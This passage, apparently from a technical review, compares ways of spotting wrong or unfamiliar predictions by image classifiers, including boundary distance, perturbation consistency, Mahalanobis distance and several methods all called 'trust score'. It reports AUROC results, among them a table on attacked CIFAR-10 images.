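where the sum covers the other classes. With ten classes, this is always between 1.05(1 − p) and 1.41(1 − p). In one of the paper's examples, the network gave a handwritten 6 a probability of 0.495 for "6" and 0.491 for "5". The formula gives a distance of 0.70, and the measured distance to the average for "6" was 0.697. A threshold on confidence would probably have rejected nearly the same images, so these results don't contradict Gogulapati's.

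### Distance to the decision boundary

Another option is to measure how far an input is from the point where the classifier would change its answer. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated the smallest change to the pixels that alters the prediction. For a ResNet-18, the median change was about five times as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones. They report that this distance detected errors better than softmax confidence on many benchmarks.

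The size of the distance means little on its own. When Yan and Weng trained the network to resist small changes to its inputs, the median distance nearly quadrupled for correct predictions and nearly tripled for wrong ones, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed at about 0.83.

A cheaper test applies a few mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and checks whether the answer stays the same. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined this method and explained why it adds so little on ordinary images. The margin is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores before softmax. They proved that a change to the image can alter the answer only if

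margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where Δ is the resulting change in the whole list of scores. If the two highest scores are 8 and 5, the margin is 3. A change of length 2 can't alter the answer, because √2 × 2 is only 2.8.

Whether the answer changes depends on the margin, which the classifier has already computed, and on how far the scores move. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of this movement hardly distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones, with an error AUROC of 0.515. For convolutional networks with only a newly trained output layer, consistency scored 0.819 and softmax confidence scored 0.876. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

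Consistency was more useful on images with added noise, where the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. It beat the margin there by 0.05 to 0.11, but a user would have to know that the images are noisy to use this advantage. Adding consistency to a combined score trained on other kinds of corruption improved its AUROC on noisy images by only 0.002.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

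Finding a classifier's errors and finding unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. A classifier can correctly recognise a dog in a blurred picture even if it was not trained on blurred pictures, and it can mistake a dog in an ordinary picture for a cat. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) uses confidence to measure how reliable a prediction is and distance to measure how unfamiliar the input is. The two measures still overlap, since confidence generally fell as distance increased.

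Researchers designed many distance methods to detect unfamiliar inputs, and these methods can be poor at finding errors. One of the best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the nearest class average, adjusting for their variance and correlations. In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.423, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

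Kalita and Singh tested it on unfamiliar inputs with 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC values below measure how well each score separated ordinary test images from other inputs, whether or not the predictions were right. The attacked images are ordinary pictures with small, calculated pixel changes that make the network give a wrong answer. Each fraction is the largest change to any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

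| Inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.841 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| Attacked images, 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.723 | 0.829 |
| Attacked images, 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Attacked images, 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.875 | 0.726 |

Distance was no better than confidence at detecting house numbers and worse at detecting other kinds of object. It did better than confidence on attacked images, where confidence was misleading because the attack makes the network very sure of the wrong class. The attacker in this test did nothing to avoid detection. When Kalita and Singh designed an attack to keep the answer stable under mild changes, consistency's AUROC at 4/255 fell from 0.81 to 0.09, though only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction. They did not try a similar attack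 on the distance.

Sikar and colleagues also gave their digit classifier images that were not digits. At the strictest threshold, it rejected 97.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs converted to the MNIST format but only 61.3% of handwritten letters, so more than a third of the letters passed as digits. It also rejected 32.2% of digits from another collection, compared with 8.2% of the MNIST digits. A user relying on such a threshold would accept many invalid inputs that resemble the training data and reject many inputs that the classifier could have handled.

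None of these tests measures how well the trust score itself, a ratio that hides the size of the two distances, detects unfamiliar inputs.

### Other methods called "trust score"

Several other methods are also called trust scores but compute something else. *TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) adjusts the input slightly until the network's confidence in its original prediction is close to 100%, then calculates the cosine similarity between the network's activations before and after the adjustment. It uses no stored examples and treats high similarity as a sign of reliability. An image that the network misclassifies with confidence close to 100% needs almost no adjustment, so its score would be high.

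*A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2022) and *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022) use a score based on whether the model's confidence was justified. With the settings in both papers, a prediction made with 90% confidence scores 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The score can help evaluate a model on labelled cases, but it can't warn a doctor about a new patient, because computing it requires the correct diagnosis.

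*Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) uses "trust score" for any number that ranks sets of possible answers by reliability. When each set contains a single class, the paper suggests using the estimated probability that the prediction is correct. Softmax confidence is one such estimate, so a trust score in this sense can be the same measure that Jiang and colleagues wanted to improve on.
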